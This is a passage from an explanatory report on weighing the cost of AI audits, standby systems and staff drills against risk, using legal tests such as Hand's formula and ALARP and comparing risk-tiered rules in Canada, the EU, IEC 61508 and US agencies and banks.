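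A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The less experienced doctors showed no significant change either, though some did few examinations in the last phase.

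The two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish situation is more like an outage, when staff who normally use a system suddenly have to work without it. If their skills take weeks to recover, they will not recover in time for a two-hour failure. Neither study involved triage, so the hospital would have to test its own nurses to know whether it has this problem.

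### What reduces shared failures, and what it costs

A standby with a different design can protect against the kind of fault that destroyed Ariane 5. Each additional independent version of a program used to cost roughly as much as the first, but AI has made extra versions much cheaper to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Maintenance still adds to the cost, because staff have to update and test both versions when the hospital changes its triage policy. If the policy itself is wrong, both versions will be wrong.

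Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify assuming two designs fail independently when software must be extremely reliable. But the hospital has a more modest goal. A fixed-rule triage program would avoid many of the faults of an online language model and cost far less than a second sophisticated system.

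A backup from a separate supplier protects against one company's outages, withdrawn models and suspended accounts. Both systems can still fail together if they rely on the same cloud, network, login service or underlying model. A second account may cost little while it is idle, but staff should ask each supplier whose services and model it uses. If both depend on the same network, a hospital could pay for another connection or keep a local backup.

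The hospital also needs to check whether the two models make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that different vendor names are weak evidence of independence, and recommends measuring independence again whenever a model changes. Suppose the main model gets 40 of 500 past cases wrong and the backup gets 50 wrong. If their errors were independent, about four cases would be wrong in both models (40 × 50 ÷ 500). If 20 cases are wrong in both, the backup repeats half of the main model's mistakes. The hospital can run this check on the cases it already uses for testing, so it mainly takes staff time after each update.

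Regular drills keep both the standby and the staff ready. Two nurses who each spend an hour a month ranking patients on paper would use 24 hours of staff time a year. If the software keeps running during the drills, patients face no extra risk, and the nurses can compare their rankings with the software's and later with the diagnoses. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend practice without AI and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it.

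The hospital should also switch real work to the standby occasionally, at a quiet time with extra staff on duty. Some of these drills should block the usual network and login page, because both may be unavailable in a real outage.

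## Weighing the cost of a control against the risk

Drills, second suppliers and outside auditors take money or staff time that an organisation could spend on something else. A control is proportionate if the harm it is likely to prevent justifies the money and time it takes. Courts and regulators judge this in three main ways, which sometimes give different answers.

### Three tests of proportionality

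On 4 January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) decided whether the barge's owner was partly to blame by comparing the probability that a barge will break away (P), the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P × L.

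Hand put no numbers into his formula. He held that in a busy wartime harbour it was fair to require an attendant on board during working hours, and he left open whether the same applied at night. He also separated the collision damage, which an attendant could not have prevented, from the loss caused by the sinking, and reduced the owner's compensation only for the sinking. L should therefore include only the losses that the precaution would have prevented.

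Legal scholars have begun applying the formula to AI. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats B as the cost of safeguards such as content filters and human oversight, and the cost of an audit or a standby system would also count. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about defining negligence this way, and that industry standards are already forming around third-party auditing. A company cannot defend itself by pointing to what its rivals do. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case in which operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though tugs commonly had none, because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo.

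British safety law favours precautions more strongly. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, takes its definition of the phrase from a 1949 case about a mine. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an employer must adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

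There is no fixed ratio of cost to benefit above which a cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high risks to the public. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* uses the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Removing the risk is worth £9,283 at 2003 values, so with a factor of ten the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000.

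Most decisions about whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) do not require employers to calculate cost against risk, because Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects them to follow recognised good practice. Where a new technology has no recognised good practice, employers have to compare the risk with the cost themselves. They would still have to do so if a few AI developers bought audits voluntarily, since HSE does not treat a high standard as compulsory just because some employers have adopted it.

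The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows authorities to act on incomplete evidence if a scientific evaluation has identified a potential danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. They must still compare the costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing, and review the measure as the evidence improves. They may also require the producer to prove that a product is safe. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives.

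Stronger versions of the principle call for regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) calls these versions "literally paralyzing" because every option, including inaction, creates some risk. If the hospital delays its triage system for a month to have it audited, patients avoid the system's hidden errors but remain exposed to the mistakes nurses make without it. A strict precautionary rule would forbid both launching and waiting. The Commission's version avoids this problem, but it leaves the acceptable level of risk to political judgement.

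Suppose a $1 million audit of a frontier developer has a 0.03% chance of preventing a $1 billion loss. On average it prevents $300,000 of harm, so under Hand's formula the company may skip it. Under ALARP, the result depends on how far the cost may exceed the benefit before the company is excused. The audit costs 3.3 times its benefit, so the company could skip it if the limit were three times, but would have to buy it if the limit were ten. Under the precautionary principle, authorities could require the audit without relying on the 0.03% figure, provided the scientific grounds for concern were good. The burden of proof also differs, because someone suing for negligence normally has to show that the precaution was worth taking, whereas under ALARP the company has to show that it was not.

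### What an audit is worth

An audit pays for itself if:

chance of a serious hidden flaw × chance that the audit finds it when lighter checks did not × share of the loss that a fix avoids × yearly loss from the flaw > price of the audit + cost of delay

The figures below are assumptions chosen to show how the formula works, not estimates for real products.

| Assumption | Drafting assistant | Hospital triage |
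|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious hidden flaw | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the audit finds it | 50% | 40% |
| Share of the loss that a fix avoids | 80% | 80% |
| Yearly loss from the flaw | $50,000 | $20 million |
| Expected saving | $4,000 | $640,000 |
| Price of the audit | $20,000 | $150,000 |

The drafting firm should not buy the audit. Even if the audit and the fix that followed were both perfect, they would save the firm only $10,000 a year on average (20% of $50,000). The saving would recur each year the flaw would otherwise have lasted, but at a saving of $4,000 a year the firm would need five years to recover the price of the audit, and its supplier will probably have changed the model by then. Having a colleague read each letter before it goes out is a better use of the money.

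For the hospital, the audit is worth about $640,000, more than four times its price of about $150,000. The $20 million loss could represent two avoidable deaths a year, valued at $10 million each. If the system would bring $1 million of benefits a year, delaying its launch by four weeks would cost about $77,000, and the 20 working days of staff time might cost another $8,000. The total cost would then be about $235,000, still well below the audit's value.

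The formula also assumes that somebody acts on the findings. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) compares the costs of three ways to use a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds: letting the model decide alone, having an inspector check every image, and calling the inspector only when the model predicts one of the more serious defects. More testing of the model was worth paying for only if the results might change which option was cheapest. For 100 images of welds with one serious defect, even perfect testing was worth no more than £5,107. For sound welds, it was worth nothing, because better information was not expected to change the choice. By the same reasoning, an audit is worth very little to a hospital that will replace its triage system next month whatever the auditor finds.

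It is easy to overestimate the chance that the audit finds the flaw, because an auditor may miss the same things as earlier checkers. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) modelled an internal audit of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. The audit team used a second agent from the same model family and relied on the provider's logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses shared a cause with the first agent's, and that the team would report a fault 60% of the time. On those assumptions, the audit revealed 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have seen.

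That number comes from a model, not from observed audits. But if the outside auditor the hospital is considering relied on a similar AI tool and did no better, the expected saving would fall from $640,000 to about $94,000, less than the audit's $150,000 cost. The hospital should therefore ask how the auditor will look for errors and insist that people check the results against real diagnoses.

For a frontier developer, a $1 million audit breaks even if it has a 0.1% chance of preventing a $1 billion loss. For example, it would break even with a 5% chance of a serious flaw, a 10% chance that the auditors find it, and a fix that avoids 20% of the loss.

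If the developer also has to delay a release by four weeks and loses $20 million in profit, the break-even chance rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate this cost. HSE addresses a similar problem in factories by letting owners count little more than the interest on delayed income when a plant will produce the same output later. A delayed AI model loses some profit for good, because rivals may overtake it by a certain date whether or not it is on sale. HSE also expects owners to consider doing the work during a planned shutdown. A developer could similarly run the audit alongside its own final tests, which would bring the break-even chance back towards 0.1%.

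### What a standby is worth

The calculation for failover is shorter. A standby pays if:

hours of downtime avoided × cost per hour > yearly cost of the standby

A backup that also fails in 10% of the main service's outages still avoids about 39 of the 43.8 hours of yearly downtime assumed earlier. Avoiding those 39 hours saves $7,800 a year if downtime costs $200 an hour, or $780,000 if it costs $20,000 an hour. The formula covers only outages, not undetected errors.

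If each of the drafting firm's 20 staff lost $10 worth of work an hour, the firm might lose $200 an hour. A complete copy of the system at $30,000 a year would be a waste. Even an account with a second supplier, at perhaps $3,000 a year including staff time for tests, may not be worth the money. If outages were spread evenly over the week, only about nine of the 39 hours would fall within a 40-hour working week, and avoiding them would save about $1,900. The account would be better value for a firm in California, since Chu and colleagues found that failures cluster in Pacific working hours.

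The cost of an hour's downtime depends on what the staff can do without the software. If each of the 39 hours cost the hospital $20,000, it could easily justify a standby that costs $200,000 a year. But suppose 30 of those hours come in short outages that nurses can handle on paper for an extra $500 an hour, and the other nine come in one long outage that overwhelms them and costs $20,000 an hour. The standby would then save $195,000, slightly less than its price, and over 90% of that saving would come from the long outage. A cheaper standby that takes an hour to start would miss most of the short outages but still cover eight hours of the long one, saving $160,000.

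Duplicating the processors that run its main model would cost a frontier developer much more. At an assumed $500 million a year, a standby that avoided 39 hours of downtime a year would break even only if each hour of downtime cost about $12.8 million. A smaller model that kept service running for essential customers, at $20 million a year, would need to save only about $513,000 an hour. Customers would bear much of the loss from downtime, so the developer would also have to decide how much of their loss to count.

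### When nobody knows the probabilities

Critics can fairly object that these probabilities are guesses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier AI poses a deeper problem, because analysts cannot list all the disasters whose probabilities they would need to estimate.

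But a rough estimate is often enough to make a decision. With the other assumptions unchanged, the hospital's audit is worth its fee if the chance of a serious hidden flaw is above 2.3%. Managers who cannot tell whether the chance is 5% or 20% can still conclude that the audit is worthwhile.

They should also test how far the answer depends on their guesses. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and gives little weight to a case against a safety measure that rests on a narrower margin. If the hospital has overestimated one of its three percentages by a factor of two, the audit is worth $320,000. That falls to $160,000, barely more than the fee, if two are twice too high, and to $80,000 if all three are. The case for the audit is therefore good but not overwhelming, and the hospital might start by paying for a small trial of the auditor's methods on past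 records.

*Operational Agency* suggests that an AI system's own risk assessments could supply the probabilities for Hand's formula. Those assessments may be useful evidence in court, but they would not help the hospital find its error. A system that ranks chest pain in women too low does so because it underestimates their risk, and its assessments would contain the same underestimate.

Break-even calculations are less helpful to the frontier developer. If experts put the chance of preventing a $1 billion loss anywhere between 0.001% and 1%, the audit is worth between $10,000 and $10 million. To improve such estimates, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. US insurers already do part of this for terrorism. The government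 has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Underwriters have little AI history to work from, so their estimates could still be badly wrong, but others could at least see which scenario accounts for most of the total and challenge it.

Another approach is to choose the option whose worst mistake is smaller. If the true chance is 0.001%, buying the audit wastes $990,000. If it is 1%, refusing the audit forgoes a net benefit of $9 million, so this approach favours buying it. The result depends on the range, though. If the highest credible chance were 0.15%, refusing would forgo only $500,000, and the same approach would favour saving the money. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related method, common in climate planning, that tests each option against many plausible futures, though they say its suitability for frontier AI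 is largely untested.

### When other people bear the harm

The hospital's $20 million loss falls mainly on patients. If its managers count only the $2 million a year they expect to pay in compensation and legal fees, the audit is worth $64,000 to them and they will not spend $150,000 on it. The formula then gives a misleading answer because the managers have left out most of the patients' losses.

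The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) requires an employer weighing a control to count every reduction in risk to workers, the public and the wider community, but only the costs that the employer itself pays. Hand's formula also includes injuries to others, and a company that expects to pay for those injuries has a reason to prevent them.

Legal liability often makes a developer pay for only part of the harm it causes. A patient who waited too long may never learn that software put her low in the queue, and so never sue. A company also cannot pay out more than it has. If a developer with $10 billion in assets caused a $100 billion disaster, it would bear at most a tenth of the loss. A $1 million audit would be worthwhile for society if it had at least a 0.001% chance of preventing the disaster, but the chance would have to be at least 0.01% for the audit to be worthwhile for the developer.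 Fear of losing customers or of a fall in the share price may narrow this gap, but only if people find out who caused the harm.

An organisation can do the calculation twice, once with only its own losses and once with everyone's. It should need little persuading to adopt a control that is worthwhile in both cases. When a control is worthwhile only if outsiders' losses are counted, as with the hospital's audit, managers under financial pressure are likely to postpone it unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer insists.

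### When the harm violates a right

Adding up losses can leave small groups unprotected. Suppose a similar flaw in the triage system affects only a small ethnic minority and has 1% as many victims. The yearly loss falls to $200,000 and the value of the audit to $6,400. The hospital would have no financial reason to look for the flaw, although those patients have the same right to fair treatment as anyone else.

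Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* explains that the EU AI Act counts threats to fundamental rights as risks but sets no numerical limit on how much bias or intrusion into privacy is acceptable. He regards deciding what is acceptable as partly a political and ethical judgement.

A better method is to treat the right as a limit and use cost only to choose among the ways of respecting it. The hospital could decide that patients with the same medical need must have the same priority whatever their sex or ethnicity, and then look for the cheapest reliable way to check this. In safety law, HSE similarly holds that a cost-benefit analysis cannot excuse a company from a statutory duty or justify an intolerable risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) recommends that regulators who want to control the pace of AI development first establish that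 developers can meet the limit on risk, and then compare the cost to customers only among the options that comply.

Cost still affects how much evidence the hospital can collect. In a random sample of 500 patient records, a group that makes up 1% of patients would have about five records, too few to detect anything but an extreme bias. If 50 hospitals that use the same system each contributed 500 records, the auditor would have about 250 from that group.

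### When a rare disaster dominates the sum

Suppose a $1 million audit has a 1% chance of preventing an ordinary $10 million loss, an expected benefit of $100,000. If it also has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a $10 trillion catastrophe, that adds $10 million to the expected benefit, and the audit looks like an excellent purchase. If that chance is really one in a billion, it adds only $10,000, and the audit looks like a poor one. The decision depends almost entirely on a difference in probability that nobody can measure.

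The problem gets worse when the risk is human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. Any control that reduced the chance at all would then be worth any cost. The paper offers ALARP to ease this problem, since it requires only what is reasonably practicable. Its help is limited, because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss. ALARP is useful here mainly because it directs attention to measures that engineers know how to carry out.

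*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes McGinnis, who argues against regulating AI for existential risks now because it would slow progress that brings extraordinary benefits. The paper replies that even Sunstein, a leading critic of strong precaution, accepts a large margin of safety for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability is unknown. In those cases, he wants regulators to choose the least costly effective measure without first proving that its benefits exceed its costs. McGinnis's objection is stronger against a ban on new models than against an audit, which might cost $1 million and take a few weeks.

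Choosing the least costly way to reduce the risk of a catastrophe also removes the need to put a dollar value on the loss. If spending $1 million on an audit would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, and spending the same amount on protecting the model from theft would reduce it by three in a million, the security work is the better purchase however large the loss would be. The developer still needs rough estimates of how much each control reduces the risk.

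A developer cannot tell from this comparison when it has spent enough. Other industries settle that by setting a limit on risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a serious cyberattack. These are easier to test, but they don't measure how likely the harm is or how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. A developer could meet the requirements of every threshold and still not know whether its yearly risk of a catastrophe was closer to one in a million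 or one in a hundred.

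## Rules that set audits and backups by level of risk

Many organisations never do these calculations, because rules from a regulator or standards body already specify which controls they need. Most of these rules sort systems by level of risk and set controls for each level. This saves work, but a system sorted by the wrong criteria gets the wrong controls.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government scales both outside review and outage planning to the level of risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies when a federal department uses software to make, or help make, a decision that affects someone's legal rights or interests, such as whether to grant a benefit. It took effect in 2019, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that officials amended it on 24 June 2025 after a fourth review. According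 to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI, and applies even when an officer makes the final decision.

The department first fills in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The department's score, as a percentage of that maximum, sets the risk level.

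| Level | Score | Typical effect of a decision | Expert review before launch | Continuity plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | None | Not required |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | Not required |
| III | 51–75% | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | At least one expert | Required |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent | At least two experts, with separate reports | Required |

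The expert review is less demanding than a third-party audit. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department chooses the reviewer, who may be a public servant. The guide recommends someone from outside the department but does not require it. Reviewers check the questionnaire and the supporting documents, but do not have to repeat the department's tests. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch, so outsiders can at least see what the reviewer examined.

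A continuity plan is also much cheaper than a standby. It has to cover how the department will carry on and recover if the system is unavailable, but the department could use either a hot standby or paper forms. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed deleting this requirement. However, the government's current peer-review guide still lists continuity strategies and contingency plans among the documents that departments should give reviewers at levels III and IV, so the requirement seems to have survived the 2025 amendments.

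The directive does not cover the hospital, which is not a federal department, but anyone may reuse the questionnaire. A triage error can kill a patient, which is irreversible, so the description of level IV seems to fit. The score might still place the system lower, because questions about the decision and its impact are worth only 60 of the 169 points, slightly more than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the maximum for decision and impact and zero on everything else would score 36% and fall in level II, which requires one reviewer and no continuity plan. No real system would score zero on everything else, but a simple program that makes grave decisions from a few harmless-looking numbers could end up a level too low.

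A department can also lower a system's level by earning points for good practice. Another 41 questions cover how the department manages the risks, and if it earns at least 62 of their 77 points, it may cut the system's risk score by 15%. For example, a system that scores 92 points, or 54%, is at level III. The deduction lowers its score to 46%, which is level II, where a continuity plan is no longer required. Yet the Government of Canada awards these points for consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, none of which keeps a service running.

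### Which European systems need an outside body

Article 43 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the makers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses assess their own products before sale, without an outside audit. The list includes software for hiring, university admissions, credit scoring and law enforcement. The maker has to check its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027.

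Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception on that list. Their makers may assess the systems themselves only if they have fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products, must do the assessment.

AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, follows the procedure in the law for that product. Outside checks are most common for this kind of AI. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation, for instance, generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and puts the software in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious or irreversible harm.

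The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage. If that were the only rule that applied, the supplier of the hospital's system could assess itself. But the software would probably also count as a medical device, and so need assessment by a notified body. A tool that ranks job applicants would not need that outside assessment under EU rules. New York is stricter and requires a yearly outside audit of such tools.

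The Act is vaguer about backups. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. The European Commission's page on the article adds that robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, so a backup is one permitted method among several. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the robustness requirement as covering unintended causes of failure and the cybersecurity requirement as covering deliberate attacks. It points out that the Act does not define "robustness", "consistent" performance or "lifecycle". Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a maker that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies.

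Article 15 also applies to the maker of the system, not the hospital that uses it. A triage system that detects a fault, stops and warns the staff might well comply, yet still leave the emergency department with no ranking of its waiting patients. The hospital's duty to keep working comes from other laws, such as the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, which requires larger healthcare providers to plan for business continuity and recovery. Those laws seem the better place for that duty, since only the hospital knows how many nurses it can spare.

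### Independence by number of deaths

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, predates modern AI. It requires someone to assess whether the system is safe, and the assessor must be more independent when the worst possible outcome is more severe. These are the minimum levels of independence in the 2010 edition for most stages of a system's life.

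| Possible consequence | Who may assess |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | An independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | An independent person or department |
| Several deaths | An independent department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | An independent organisation |

Where the table offers a choice of assessor, the more independent one is appropriate if the design is complex, the technology is new, or the company has little experience with similar designs. All three conditions would usually apply to a system built on a large language model.

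An "independent organisation" can be a separate part of the same company if it has its own management and resources. Such an assessor would not count as independent under the European Commission's Code of Practice.

The hospital would also have to decide whether to count consequences by individual error or by the flaw that causes them. Each wrong ranking endangers one patient, which suggests the second row. But the same flaw affects every similar patient until somebody finds it, so it could cause several deaths over a year, which puts the system in the third row. Counting by flaw seems more sensible for software that repeats its mistakes.

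IEC 61508 also scales redundancy. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on how often a safety function may fail. A rarely needed function may fail up to one time in ten at SIL 1, but no more than one time in 10,000 at SIL 4. One of the standard's methods then sets how much spare hardware the design needs. Under this method, a complex component can support only SIL 1 on its own if 60% to 90% of its failures are harmless or detected automatically. A design using such components can reach SIL 2 if it still works after one fault, and SIL 3 if it still works after two.

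If the component detects enough of its own failures to raise the share above 90%, it can reach SIL 2 without a duplicate. Better detection can therefore replace some redundancy, which is useful for AI systems whose errors otherwise go unnoticed. The calculation concerns hardware faults. Extra copies would not protect against a design error like the one in Ariane 5, and the standard addresses such errors through strict development and testing methods.

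### American agencies and banks

The US government sorts its own AI into two categories, compared with Canada's four levels. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, separates "high-impact" systems from the rest. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements* (2025) explains that a system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff and offer people a human review.

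That list does not include outside auditors. A copy of the memo, which may be a draft, tells agencies to set up "an independent review" of high-impact uses before officials accept the risk. The ACLU (2025) published the copy after its release under freedom of information law. The phrase leaves unclear whether the reviewer must come from another agency or from outside government.

The agency must have a plan to stop using a high-impact system if it performs badly, and to keep it off until it is fixed. If the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk, it must stop using the system permanently. This fail-safe approach works for software that screens grant applications, because the applications can wait. At a federal veterans' hospital, a plan to switch off the triage system would also need to cover who ranks the patients afterwards.

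In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It bases a model's "materiality" on the model's purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Material models warrant rigorous testing and "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. These experts can be the bank's own staff. The guidance treats the rigour of a review as more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation, whereas IEC 61508 sets minimum levels of organisational separation.

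Banks would normally validate a model before using it, but the Federal Reserve's guidance allows for cases where an urgent business need requires using it sooner. The bank should then limit the model's use or monitor it more closely until validation is complete. Under the guidance, banks should also consider how models that share data or assumptions could fail together. The guidance does not set a level of risk at which a bank needs a backup.

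It excludes generative AI and agents, so it does not cover a bank's language-model chatbot. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. In April the regulators were planning to ask for information about generative AI and agents, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

### A yearly assessment for everyone

The voluntary controls of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, set a yearly minimum for audits whatever the level of risk. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) calls for organisations that use AI to have independent assessments "at least annually", and warns them not to rely solely on their providers' audits. A separate control asks for audit plans based on risk, so a riskier system can get a deeper or more frequent assessment.

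For the drafting firm, a yearly outside audit would cost five times what it was expected to save. The firm could spend less by using internal assessors, which the Cloud Security Alliance seems to accept as long as the people who run the AI do not control them. Even that is awkward in a firm of 20, where the person who runs the assistant may be the only one who understands it.

A flat rule has one advantage, which is that organisations cannot argue that they are exempt, as New York's employers could. But if regulators required every user to have a yearly assessment, most of the money would go on systems like the drafting assistant, and the few qualified auditors would have less time for hospitals. Requiring a short yearly declaration of what each system does, with audits only above a set level of risk, would keep much of the advantage for much less money.

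### What the levels measure

| Rule | What raises the level | Who examines the system | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian directive | Severity and reversibility, plus points for data and technology | Experts from level II | Continuity plan from level III |
| EU AI Act | A listed use or a regulated type of product | Usually the maker; a notified body for many regulated products and some biometric systems | Optional means to robustness |
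| IEC 61508 | Severity of injury and number of deaths | A person, department or organisation | More fault tolerance at higher SILs |
| OMB memo | Output is a principal basis for a significant decision | The agency | Plan to stop using the system |
| US bank guidance | Exposure and purpose | Objective experts, inside or outside the bank | No set level |

Every rule in the table takes some account of severity. Reversibility also matters because it determines how much an organisation loses by finding an error late. After an audit, a department can pay arrears to a family that was wrongly refused a benefit and may have gone short in the meantime, but it cannot undo a death. If two flaws do equal harm at first, an audit before launch is therefore worth more for the one with permanent effects.

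Scale is easy to overlook when each decision is small. A flaw that costs each of a million people $20 does as much financial damage as one that costs a single company $20 million, but it is less likely to draw a complaint. The Federal Reserve accounts for scale directly, through portfolio size, and the Government of Canada suggests reassessing a system more often when it affects many people.

Autonomy, or how far the system acts without a person, is a less reliable criterion. The phrase "a principal basis" allows the same argument as New York's law, because an agency can say that its officials give the score little weight. Outsiders can't easily check this, and officials may give the score more weight as they get used to trusting it. Canada avoids most of this argument by covering any system that assists the decision.

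None of these rules classifies systems mainly by how much people depend on the service. Canada uses the same score to decide which systems need continuity plans and which need expert reviews. IEC 61508 comes closest, since it specifies how reliably a safety function must work when someone needs it. How much people depend on the service is the most important criterion for failover, and an organisation that relies on its legal category alone may never consider it.

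### When a minor tool becomes essential

Suppose the drafting firm's AI assistant starts as a convenience. Over the next two years, the firm takes on more clients, promises them replies within an hour, and hires no one. An outage would now stop the business, even though the software, its purpose and the clients' legal rights have not changed.

Most of the rules would not catch a firm's growing reliance on an AI assistant. The Government of Canada's scope guide treats a system as new if the department upgrades its analysis, applies it to different people or uses it for another service. The guide's examples don't include growing reliance, although a scheduled review might pick it up. They also don't include a move to a different cloud host, even though the new host might also run the backup. Under the EU AI Act, the firm would take on the duties of a high-risk system's maker if it began using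 the assistant to rank job applicants, because that changes the assistant's purpose. It would not take on those duties merely by depending on the assistant more.

The bank guidance suits this case best. The Federal Reserve suggests that banks keep a list of the models they consider immaterial and monitor the conditions under which those models could become material. The drafting firm could similarly monitor the value of the work each employee loses per hour of downtime, which it initially assumed was $10. An account with a second supplier costs about $3,000 a year and would avoid about nine working hours of downtime, so it would pay for itself if the loss exceeded about $16 an hour for each of the 20 staff. The firm could update its estimate once a year by asking staff what they would do if the assistant were down for the afternoon.

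### When the organisation scores itself

A department that fills in its own questionnaire has a reason to want a low score. The Government of Canada also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the correct one. On questions about risk, not knowing the answer therefore makes a system look safer. A system with 45 points scores 27%, just inside level II. If the department cannot answer questions that would have added four of those points, the score drops to 24% and no expert has to review the system.

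The instruction makes some sense, because departments first complete the questionnaire at the start of a project, when many answers really are unknown. By the time they complete it again, shortly before launch, they should have found the answers. Giving any remaining unknowns the highest score would give departments a reason to find out.

Reviewers must confirm a system's level before they go further, which is a good safeguard at level II and above. But a system wrongly placed in level I never gets a reviewer. The main protection against that error is that departments must post their results online, where a journalist or an applicant's lawyer can challenge them. The central government could also recheck a random sample of level I systems, much as the regulator's scheme in Gujarat rechecked a fifth of auditors' readings.

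The EU AI Act has a similar weak point. The maker of a system on the high-risk list may decide that the system poses no significant risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task. The maker has to document its reasons, but it makes the first judgement itself. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption, which rules out many of the cases where makers would most want to use it.

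### When errors are grave and outages are not

A benefits office might use software to help decide which families to investigate for fraud. A falsely accused family could lose its income and its home. If the software went down for a week, investigators could work through older cases with little harm to anyone. This system needs a thorough audit but hardly any backup. In Canada it would probably reach level III or higher and also need a continuity plan, but the plan could be a one-page instruction to wait until the software is working again. A rule that required a hot standby at that level would waste a lot of money.

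The opposite case, where a system's decisions can do little harm but an outage can do a lot, is more dangerous. If a program that distributes emergency calls among operators who can all handle any call makes a poor choice, the caller waits a few seconds longer, but if the program stops, phones may not ring at all. Someone who rated only the harm from its decisions would put it in a low level, where the Canadian directive requires no continuity plan, though general rules for critical services might still require one.

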